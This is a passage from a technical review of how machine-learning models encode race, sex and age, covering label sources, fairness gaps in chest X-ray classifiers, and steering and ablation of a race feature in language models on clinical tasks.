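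The steering results are easier to reconcile with Robbani's. Jahanparast and colleagues tested whether amplifying features strongly enough can change the output. Replacing the identity in the prompt tests how much the output changes when the model processes a different person. An auditor who claims that a model uses an attribute should say which of these two effects the evidence shows.

### Where the labels come from

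Robbani's groups are based on what panel members reported about themselves. Many other studies assign labels to texts or names, and the labelling rule can affect a feature's score more than the choice of model or probe does.

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained linear probes and small neural networks to detect identity groups in eight datasets, using embeddings from 11 families of models (*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, ESANN, April 2026). The linear probes were slightly better on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so there is usually little reason to use anything more complicated. Scores varied much more between datasets. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores the share of positive cases.

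| Dataset | Which texts count as positive | Linear probes' scores across model families |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | biographies, with gender taken from the pronouns | 0.97–1.00 |
| Jigsaw | comments that mention the group at all | 0.16–0.60 |
| SBIC | posts in which hate speech targets the group | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | posts in which hate speech targets the group | 0.11–0.23 |

Jigsaw's rule labels a comment that mentions Muslims without attacking them as positive, while SBIC's rule labels it as negative. A feature that responded to every mention of Muslims would therefore score well on Jigsaw and badly on SBIC, even though the model is the same. A group's rarity also lowers this kind of score, but Schröder and colleagues found no clear relation between scores and group size, and suspect that the labelling rules hide other effects.

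First names are another common source of labels. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) derived a gender direction from word pairs such as "she" and "he" in four language models. For 470 first names, activations along this direction correlated strongly with the share of women among each name's bearers in US Social Security data. When they labeled each name "female" or "male" using a 50% cutoff, a classifier using only this direction was right for 68% to 81% of names, depending on the model. The cutoff gives the same label to a name with 51% female bearers and a name with 99%.

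The activations also depended on the person's occupation. Adding that the person was a nurse moved them in the feminine direction, and stereotypically male jobs moved them the other way, most of all for ambiguous names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, similarly found linear representations of users' demographics inferred from names and occupations. A feature that matches recorded gender may therefore, like Hai and Li's gender probe, partly reflect occupation.

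An and colleagues then tested whether the gender direction could predict biased outputs. They inserted the names into biographies and had the models guess the person's occupation. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how strongly activations along the gender direction correlated with the probability of the right answer, and how strongly accuracy correlated with the share of people with that name who are women. Across occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in one model and 0.76 in another. But the activation-based measure did not show the bias in results for nurses and journalists, and it wrongly indicated bias for physicians and accountants.

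Labels based on names describe how other people are likely to perceive an applicant. They suit an audit of whether a hiring model treats applicants with typically female names differently, but are less suitable for an audit of how women fare, because women with ambiguous or typically male names get the wrong label. Selecting names by race similarly leaves people out. An and colleagues required at least 90% of a name's bearers to belong to one racial or ethnic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Seghal and colleagues, 2026) used the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Black applicants whose names are common in every group don't appear in such tests.

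Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of indicating a user's identity: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". They found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) points to a possible reason inside the model. It describes separate probes for explicit racial labels and for indirect cues such as country or language. The two kinds of probe identified only partly overlapping sets of neurons, so neither set alone would cover everything the model associates with race. The explicit probes found general words such as "African" and "Asian", while the indirect probe for Black or African American people found places such as Haiti and Nigeria.

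Self-reports avoid guessing, but they depend on the options the survey offers and on how researchers combine the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) took its ground truth from the World Values Survey, where people place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. The paper counted answers from 1 to 3 as "liberal" and answers from 8 to 10 as "conservative", which left people in the middle out of both groups. A feature that separates the two ends of a scale may still be unable to place people between them.

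Comparisons with survey data may leave out small groups entirely. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a survey dataset with 54 possible combinations of demographic attributes, of which 28 had enough respondents in China and 23 in the United States. Robbani required at least 30 respondents per group. This is statistically sensible, but a good overall correlation is then not evidence about the groups that were too small to include.

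### Why agreement does not validate a category

Social scientists distinguish a construct, such as political ideology, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a recorded value. Kim, Evans and Schein note that "political perspective" can mean several things. They chose one meaning, a position on the American liberal-conservative axis, and measured it with DW-NOMINATE voting scores. Their correlations test whether the activations match that measure. Political scientists use other evidence to study the separate question of whether those scores capture what people mean by political perspective.

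Researchers usually judge a measure's validity by checking whether it covers the important parts of the construct, agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and predicts what the construct should predict. A feature that matches a recorded category is a poor choice for the second check, because the model learned from texts written by people who use the same categories. If official forms and newspapers both put people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent under "Asian", a model trained on the newspapers can easily have a feature that matches the forms. The match shows that the category is in common use, but it would be just as close if the category were a bad one for the purpose at hand.

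Models can also make categories look more coherent than they are. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predicted answers reproduced the pattern of correlations between the scales but exaggerated their strength, even after a correction for measurement error in the human data. Validating the scales on the models' answers would therefore overstate how closely they are related in people.

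An audit's findings can depend on the categories it uses. Suppose a bank's form has a single box for two communities, each with 100 applicants, and the bank approves 90 from the first and 50 from the second. The approval rate for the box is 70%, so if everyone else's rate is also 70%, the audit finds no gap. Even a feature that matched the box perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, would not reveal the 40-point difference between the two communities.

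## Encoded race, sex and age and unequal error rates in medical imaging

Medical imaging is a good place to test whether encoding a sensitive attribute leads to unequal outcomes. Hospitals store images with each patient's diagnosis, age, sex and often self-reported race, so researchers can use the same records to get labels for a probe and calculate error rates for an audit.

### Race in chest X-rays

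In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists had widely assumed nobody could do. On chest X-rays from a collection not used in training, the AUROC was at least 0.91 for Asian, Black and White patients. Networks also recognised race from CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms (AUROC 0.81).

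Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks recognised race. A model given only the patients' diagnoses predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61 in one collection and 0.57 in another, and body-mass index alone gave 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. One ninth of the image was usually enough to identify race, so covering part of it would not hide race.

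Models can predict patients' demographic attributes unusually well from chest X-rays. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for every attribute in chest X-rays, while AUROCs across all image types ranged from 0.642, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.986. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions did not carry over well to another institution and seemed to depend on known confounders.

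If a network can learn to recognise race from medical images, the images contain information about race. This doesn't show that a network trained to detect disease encodes that information, let alone uses it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities in performance, but they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. They based this claim on earlier evidence of unequal error rates, including *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, where underdiagnosis means that a model classifies an ill patient as healthy. It is well documented that images contain information about race and that error rates are unequal, but a link between the two needs separate evidence.

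### Retraining the last layer

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined a test of whether race can be predicted from a disease detector's activations. A researcher takes a trained detector, freezes every layer except the last, and replaces the last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer is a linear probe on the activations that the old layer used to predict disease. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about race, but this alone does not show that the detector relies on that information to predict disease.

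Glocker and colleagues distinguish three ways in which predicting disease and predicting race could be related. In scenario A, the two tasks depend on different activations, so race could not be predicted from a network that keeps only what it needs to predict disease. In scenario B, both tasks depend on the same activations but combine them differently. In scenario C, both tasks depend on the same activations and combine them in much the same way, so a layer that solves one task partly solves the other.

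Scenario B is the one that causes trouble. Suppose that a network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and four kinds of patient.

| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The disease layer adds the activations, so it gives the same output for ill patients from both groups. A retrained layer can subtract one activation from the other and identify the group with an AUROC of 1, even though group membership has no effect on the diagnosis.

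Success is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses the encoded information. Glocker and colleagues compare the procedure to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Success is necessary only for showing use by the last layer, which can't use information that never reaches it. Earlier layers could use race to adjust the activations until the groups look alike, much as the second loan policy used group membership to give both groups the same approval rate.

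Glocker and colleagues applied the test to four sets of frozen layers to see what results it would give for networks that could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. They used 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients in the CheXpert collection.

| What the frozen layers learned from | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
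| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on White patients could not have learned that disease rates differ by race, and the ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, but both did about as well as the real disease detector. An auditor who reported only the first row would therefore have described the images more than the detector.

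Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease no better than the ordinary disease detector, but recognised race much better. Its average AUROC was about 0.17 higher for race and about 0.07 higher for sex than that of the disease detector with a retrained last layer. If diagnosis had depended heavily on race, the disease detector would probably have represented race more strongly.

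Glocker and colleagues then looked at the directions in which the activations varied most. In the jointly trained network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth, which resembles scenario B. The ordinary detector showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. However, statistical tests showed that its output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was distributed differently in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they warn that inspecting plots can miss weak relationships.

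### Making the patients comparable

The same study examined the unequal error rates. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, and fewer of them had pleural effusion (33% against 41% and 42%). Such differences can shift a group's error rates even if the model does not use race. To remove these differences, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set, drawing X-rays with replacement until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. They kept the decision threshold fixed where the overall false-positive rate was 20%.

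| Result on CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": false positives, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| "No finding": false positives, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion: true positives, original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Pleural effusion: true positives, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |

A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The disparity in these errors disappeared on CheXpert after resampling. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the false-positive rate for Black patients fell from 25% to 21%, which removed most of the gap. Disparities were similar whether models were tested on the collection they were trained on or on the other one, which also suggests that the make-up of the test set was largely responsible.

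The disparity for pleural effusion remained. Moving the threshold for Black patients would catch more of their effusions but also cause more false alarms. It would not remove the whole disparity, because their AUROC on the resampled CheXpert data was also lower (0.85, against 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two groups). The cause is unknown. Doctors may have missed the condition more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong in a way that resampling can't correct.

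Ill Black patients in the original data received false all-clears more often, whatever the reason, so the first gap could still have harmed patients even though it disappears after resampling. An auditor needs the original test set to report unequal outcomes among a hospital's actual patients. To investigate the cause, the auditor also needs the resampled set, which measures what would happen if the groups were alike in age and disease.

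In one case, larger differences in the activations did accompany larger differences in performance. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues compared their detector with a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They tested for sex and race differences along the three directions that mainly captured disease, and 10 of 12 tests were significant for the foundation model, compared with four of 12 for the detector. They measured performance as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For pleural effusion in Black patients, classifiers built on the foundation model scored 10.7% to 11.6% below their own average across groups, and the disparities were substantially larger than the detector's. But comparing two models can't separate the effect of encoding from the effects of their other differences.

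### Thousands of models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four diagnoses, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race together. To measure encoding, they froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the attribute from the network's last layer of activations.

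Yang and colleagues defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of errors that leave an ill patient untreated. These errors are false positives for "no finding" and false negatives for the other diagnoses. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30 percentage points for some diagnoses. They reported five correlations between encoding and the fairness gap.

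| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation | Variance in the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | age | 0.82 | 67% |
| No finding | sex and race | 0.81 | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | age | 0.81 | 66% |
| Pleural effusion | race | 0.71 | 50% |
| Collapsed lung | sex | 0.59 | 35% |

These five correlations are strong, but each is based on far fewer than 3,456 models. The published p-values imply about 24 to 34 data points per correlation. The five were also selected from 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute.

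Several training methods reduced the gaps with little loss of overall AUROC. One of them, DANN, trains a second network to predict the attribute from the main model's activations, while training the main model to make those predictions fail. However, fairer models tended to be worse in other respects. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that a predicted risk of 30%, for example, was closer to the actual rate for one group than for the other.

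### Results at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that detected disease well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but their fairness in Boston did not reliably predict their fairness elsewhere. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had negative correlations, and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

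A gap can open because a change of hospital harms one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in error for group 1) − (change in error for group 2)

One network trained on CheXpert had almost equal false-positive rates for women and men when predicting "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

For developers with data from only one hospital, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model that encoded demographic attributes least gave smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN also gave the smallest average gap of the six training methods. The p-value for the first comparison, below 10⁻⁹³, exaggerates the evidence from 42 overlapping combinations of hospital, diagnosis and attribute, because it comes from comparing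 1,000 statistical resamples of each average. The evidence about race is weaker still, since only one of the five outside collections recorded it.

### From many models to one

A developer can use these correlations to choose between models, but an auditor usually has a single model and wants to know whether it is unfair. With the correlation of 0.71, if gaps across models averaged 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4, a model whose encoding is one standard deviation above average would have a predicted gap of 10 + 0.71 × 4, or about 13 points. The standard deviation around that prediction would be 4 × √(1 − 0.71²), or 2.8 points, so about 95% of such models would have gaps between 7 and 18 points. An auditor who measures the model's actual gap does not need this estimate.

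The correlation doesn't show that encoding causes the gap either. The models differed in their training settings, and a setting that makes a network fit its training data more closely could strengthen encoding and widen the gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it for its predictions, but they conclude that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts", which is more than the correlations show. Their results with DANN are better evidence because they used training to change the encoding, although such training can also change other things about the network.

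Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found no such pattern in a smaller comparison of six models. They measured how much each model's disease predictions worsened when they removed linear information about race. One of the two models that worsened most had the smallest difference in AUROC between racial groups (0.056), while the model that worsened least had one of the largest (0.083). Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they show that a model whose predictions worsen more does not always have a larger difference between groups.

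### Why a fair detector may have to encode the group

A model can also encode race, sex or age simply because it detects disease well. Suppose that 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease. A detector has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The results for 1,000 patients from each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
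|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 400 | 200 |
| Ill patients with a positive result | 320 | 160 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 120 | 160 |
| All positive results | 440 (44%) | 320 (32%) |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 73% | 50% |

Demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points. More generally, if π is the disease rate and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, the share of positive results in a group is

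π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their shares of positive results differ by (π_A − π_B)(TPR − FPR), where π is each group's disease rate. Here the difference is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is zero only if the disease rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case ill and healthy patients are equally likely to test positive.

Now suppose that the detector's activations contain no information about group membership, so that they have the same distribution in both groups. The detector computes its result from the activations alone, so the positive rates would be equal, but they are 44% and 32%. The activations must therefore contain some information about group membership, even though the detector satisfies equalized odds.

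This requires little encoding. Predicting group A from the positive or negative result gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.44 − 0.32)/2 = 0.56. Predicting it from the patients' true disease status would give 0.60, and a probe could not exceed that if the activations carried group information only through disease status. An AUROC of 0.98 for sex would need another explanation. An auditor can look for one by training the probe on ill and healthy patients separately, as in the comparisons within each hospital. If disease status were the only link between group and activations, the AUROC would be 0.5 in both sets.

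### Removing demographic information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, develop this argument into a criticism of methods that try to remove demographic information altogether. They distinguish two aims. Marginal invariance requires the activations to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome, such as ill patients. With Z for the activations, A for the group and Y for the outcome, the two conditions are

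P(Z | A) = P(Z)  and  P(Z | A, Y) = P(Z | Y)

The first guarantees demographic parity and the second guarantees equalized odds, provided that the model makes its decisions from Z alone.

Marginal invariance limits accuracy when disease rates differ between groups. If a share p of each group receives a positive result, a group with disease rate π must have an error rate of at least |π − p|. The error rates of two groups must therefore add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. In the example, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 20 percentage points for any detector that satisfied marginal invariance, and all the errors might occur in one group.

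Parikh and colleagues tested both aims on five tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, and on two diagnoses from CheXpert. They widened the differences in outcome rates between groups, for instance by removing half of the positive cases among women in CheXpert. They then compared ordinary training with methods meant to make the groups' activations alike, in 1,800 runs on tabular data and 60 on X-rays. The table gives averages for the Dutch census and for edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

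| Data and training aim | AUROC for the outcome | AUROC of the best probe for the group | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
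| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The last column shows the difference between groups in the share of positive results that are correct. In the worked example, the shares were 73% and 50%.

The census results fit the theory closely. Removing almost all information about the group nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the model much less accurate. The equalized odds gap also rose on three of the other four tabular datasets.

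The X-ray results are more favourable to removal. Marginal invariance halved the equalized odds gap for edema and reduced it from 0.09 to 0.05 for enlarged hearts. However, it also made the reliability of positive results less equal between groups and worsened calibration. The ordinary edema model encoded sex with an AUROC of 0.98 among patients with the same diagnosis, so differences in disease rates can't explain the encoding. Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce such unnecessary encoding but not aim to eliminate it. Removal was incomplete in every experiment, and they suspect that earlier successes with removal methods also depended on incomplete removal.

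Their theory may also help explain why fairness transfers badly between hospitals. If disease rates change in one group but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, class-conditional invariance still holds but marginal invariance fails. In one experiment, the parity gap of a marginally invariant model rose from 0.02 to 0.19 as the outcome rates diverged, while the equalized odds gap of a class-conditional model stayed low, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. But hospitals also differ in equipment and in how ill their patients are, and the theorem does not cover those differences.

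If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, class-conditional invariance hides this medically important difference by making the groups' activations alike. A model may also need to use a patient's group to make the distributions match, so removing group information from the activations can itself involve treating similar patients differently.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a method that reduced demographic structure on CheXpert by 59%, with a slight loss of AUROC. That percentage can't show whether the method removed unnecessary encoding or information that accurate diagnosis requires.

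### Encoding, fairness and privacy

Demographic encoding also raises a privacy concern, because it might make it easier to tell whose records a model learned from. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested this on three frozen foundation models. For each configuration, they trained 200 small classifiers on the embeddings, each using a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. They measured how well the classifiers' outputs revealed whether a patient was in their training data.

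Patients were no easier to identify when the embeddings encoded their age, sex or race more strongly. After allowing for factors such as how unusual a patient's images were, the correlation was at most 0.035 in either direction in all 72 comparisons on CheXpert. Askari and Golnari used equivalence tests, which, unlike a non-significant result alone, can support the claim that a relationship is negligible. The exceptions were six comparisons for age in a second collection, where the correlations were negative. Longer training mattered far more. With one foundation model, training the same classifier for 30 passes through the data instead of five raised the AUROC for identifying included patients from 0.69 to 0.91, without improving diagnosis.

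Askari and Golnari removed the linear information about age, sex and race from the embeddings and retrained the classifiers. The privacy risk they measured barely changed with either model, but the gap in underdiagnosis rates between age groups narrowed. Patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group, and removing the information reduced the difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO.

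The results for race were inconclusive. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. Removal also reversed one of the age gaps. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

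Kim and colleagues found less benefit from a similar procedure on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They measured 24 patient characteristics. For each one, they removed the linear information about it, retrained a linear classifier and recorded the fall in AUROC for ten findings.

| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
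| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The most strongly encoded of the three characteristics mattered least. How closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records predicted the falls better than how strongly it was encoded, and explained about half of their variance. Removing race barely changed the average AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which was 0.070 instead of 0.071. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079. Removing age and the two heart conditions together did not systematically narrow the gaps between age groups either.

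That last result may not contradict Askari and Golnari, because the two studies measured different gaps. Suppose a model adds the same amount to the "healthy" score of every patient under 40. The ranking of patients within that age group doesn't change, so neither does the group's AUROC. But the model now classifies more of the group's ill patients as healthy, so underdiagnosis rises. Removing information about age could undo this shift and reduce the gap in underdiagnosis without changing the gap in AUROC.

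Both studies also retrained their classifiers after the removal, so their results show how a new classifier performs without linear information about an attribute, but not necessarily how much the original classifier used that attribute. Nonlinear information also remained. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network still recovered sex from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

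## Experiments that change a feature and measure the decision

To find out what an existing model does with an attribute, researchers ablate or steer a feature while the model processes a case, and compare the new decision with the original one. Unlike in the X-ray studies, they don't retrain the model.

Changing a feature can show whether it affects a decision or is only correlated with it. Suppose a hospital's language model rates patients as more dangerous when a certain feature is active. The feature may raise the rating, or the word "police" in the patient's notes may separately activate the feature and raise the rating. Researchers can test this by ablating the feature without changing the notes. If the ratings fall, the feature was contributing to them.

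Changing the input is also an intervention. If a model decides differently on two applications that differ only in the name, it uses something about the name. This test doesn't require looking inside the model. Changing a feature adds information about which internal representation carries the effect.

### A race feature in clinical notes

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) follows a single feature from recorded race to clinical decisions. The researchers used discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, for adults who had reported their race as White or Black. They ran one summary per patient through two versions of the language model Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. An SAE decomposed the activations at every token into about 16,000 features, and the researchers kept each feature's highest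 activation in the note.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict race from these maxima, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In both models, the feature with the largest weight was one for African American ethnicity. That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

The features' existing labels were based on general text and often didn't suit clinical notes. One feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on text about heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new labels from examples in the notes.

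The race feature was most active on words such as "Black" and "African-American". It was also active on mentions of conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, had a similar feature. These examples come from the notes with the highest activations, so they show that the association exists but not how often it matters.

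### Whether explicit mentions explain the scores

Ahsan and Wallace point out that the prediction is harder than searching for the word, because only 4.3% of the notes mention race. But a few mentions can help the prediction considerably if they are concentrated in one group. The earlier formula for sparse evidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 + m/2 for a feature that is active on a share m of Black patients' notes and on no others. An AUROC of 0.63 requires m to be 26%, and 0.72 requires 44%.

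Ahsan and Wallace do not report how many patients were in each group or whose notes contained the mentions. The table shows what the feature would score under different assumptions if it responded only to explicit mentions of Black patients' race.

| Black patients in the sample | Mentions that are in their notes | Their notes that mention race | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 8.6% | 0.543 |
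| 20% | all | 21.5% | 0.608 |
| 10% | all | 43% | 0.715 |
| 10% | one in ten | 4.3% | 0.522 |

If the groups were balanced, explicit mentions of race could not come close to explaining either score. But if doctors recorded race only for Black patients, explicit mentions could explain the 0.63 score in a sample where Black patients made up no more than about 17%, and the 0.72 score where they made up no more than about 10%. Both scenarios are plausible, so the 4.3% figure doesn't show whether explicit mentions explain the scores.

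The difference between the two models doesn't show whether the feature responds to indirect evidence of race either. Both models processed the same notes, so the larger model's feature may respond more to indirect evidence, or it may just miss fewer of the mentions. Scoring the feature on the 95.7% of notes without a mention would test this. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on those notes would show that the feature tracks race through other words.

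### Steering the race feature

Because the feature was active on words connected with violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether raising it would make patients seem more dangerous. They gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no, then give its reasons. During steering, the new activation of the race feature was

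z′ = z + α · z_max

where z_max is the largest activation of any feature on that input. The researchers set α to 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one.

| Model | Race of the feature they raised | Outputs that named this race | Change in patients rated at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| 2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| 9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| 9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

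The Black feature has a very large effect, but the comparison between the races is less exact than the table suggests. Ahsan and Wallace found no feature specific to White people in the layers they had used for the Black feature, because the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They had to take the White feature from later layers and, in the larger model, use a much larger α of 0.9.

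They also chose each α on 100 separate accounts, using the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce "yes" answers. Since the model wrote down a race before answering, the steering may have worked mainly by making it write "African American" and then answer based on those words. The model would still be using race, but the feature might not have affected the answer directly.

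None of the models' reasons mentioned race, so a doctor who read only the reasons could not have told that race made the difference. In one example, before steering, the smaller model wrote that the note didn't mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk, and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as the reasons.

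### Ablation in simple and realistic tasks

If raising the feature creates bias, removing (ablating) it might reduce bias. Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent short case histories of patients with a given condition, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablating the feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, originally | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
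|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation won every time, although the researchers had picked conditions on which the feature was strongly active.

The more realistic tasks used accounts of real patients and written pain cases. Ahsan and Wallace put either "African-American" or "white" into each account, or swapped the race in the pain case, and measured the model's preference for answering "yes":

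preference = logit(yes) − logit(no)

The average gap in preference between the two versions was between 0.15 and 0.51 logits, depending on the task and model. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If a model were undecided for a White patient, a gap of 0.15 would raise the chance of "yes" for the other version to 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would raise it to 62%. The direction of the gap also varied. On whether to offer pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

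This time the researchers ablated every feature they could find that concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap did not change in three of the five tasks. It fell by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids, and by 0.03 from 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although it overshot for cocaine abuse.

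Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few places for simple tasks, but mix it with clinical concepts when reasoning about a detailed history. The tasks also differ in where race comes from. In the invented cases, the model chooses a race, and ablation weakens its tendency to favour one. The realistic accounts already state the race, which may affect the answer without passing through the ablated features.

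### Features chosen by correlation or by effect

Ahsan and Wallace looked for features that respond to race, but these may not be the features that most influence the output. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used Gemma 2 9B to compare choosing features by what they respond to with choosing them by their influence.

They had the model assign a race or gender to 400 first names, and a race, gender or education level to 41 professions. They selected features by the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and the demographic label. They also selected features by effect, using attribution, which estimates how much the probability of the model's answer would change if the feature were zero. They then ablated the top 100 features in each layer from each method.

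The names served as a control, since a good edit should weaken stereotypes about jobs while leaving the model able to recognise that a name is usually female. The researchers measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

where P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c and R(c) is the share in a reference distribution. It is zero when the two distributions match. For race and gender the reference gave every category an equal share, and for education it came from American labour statistics.

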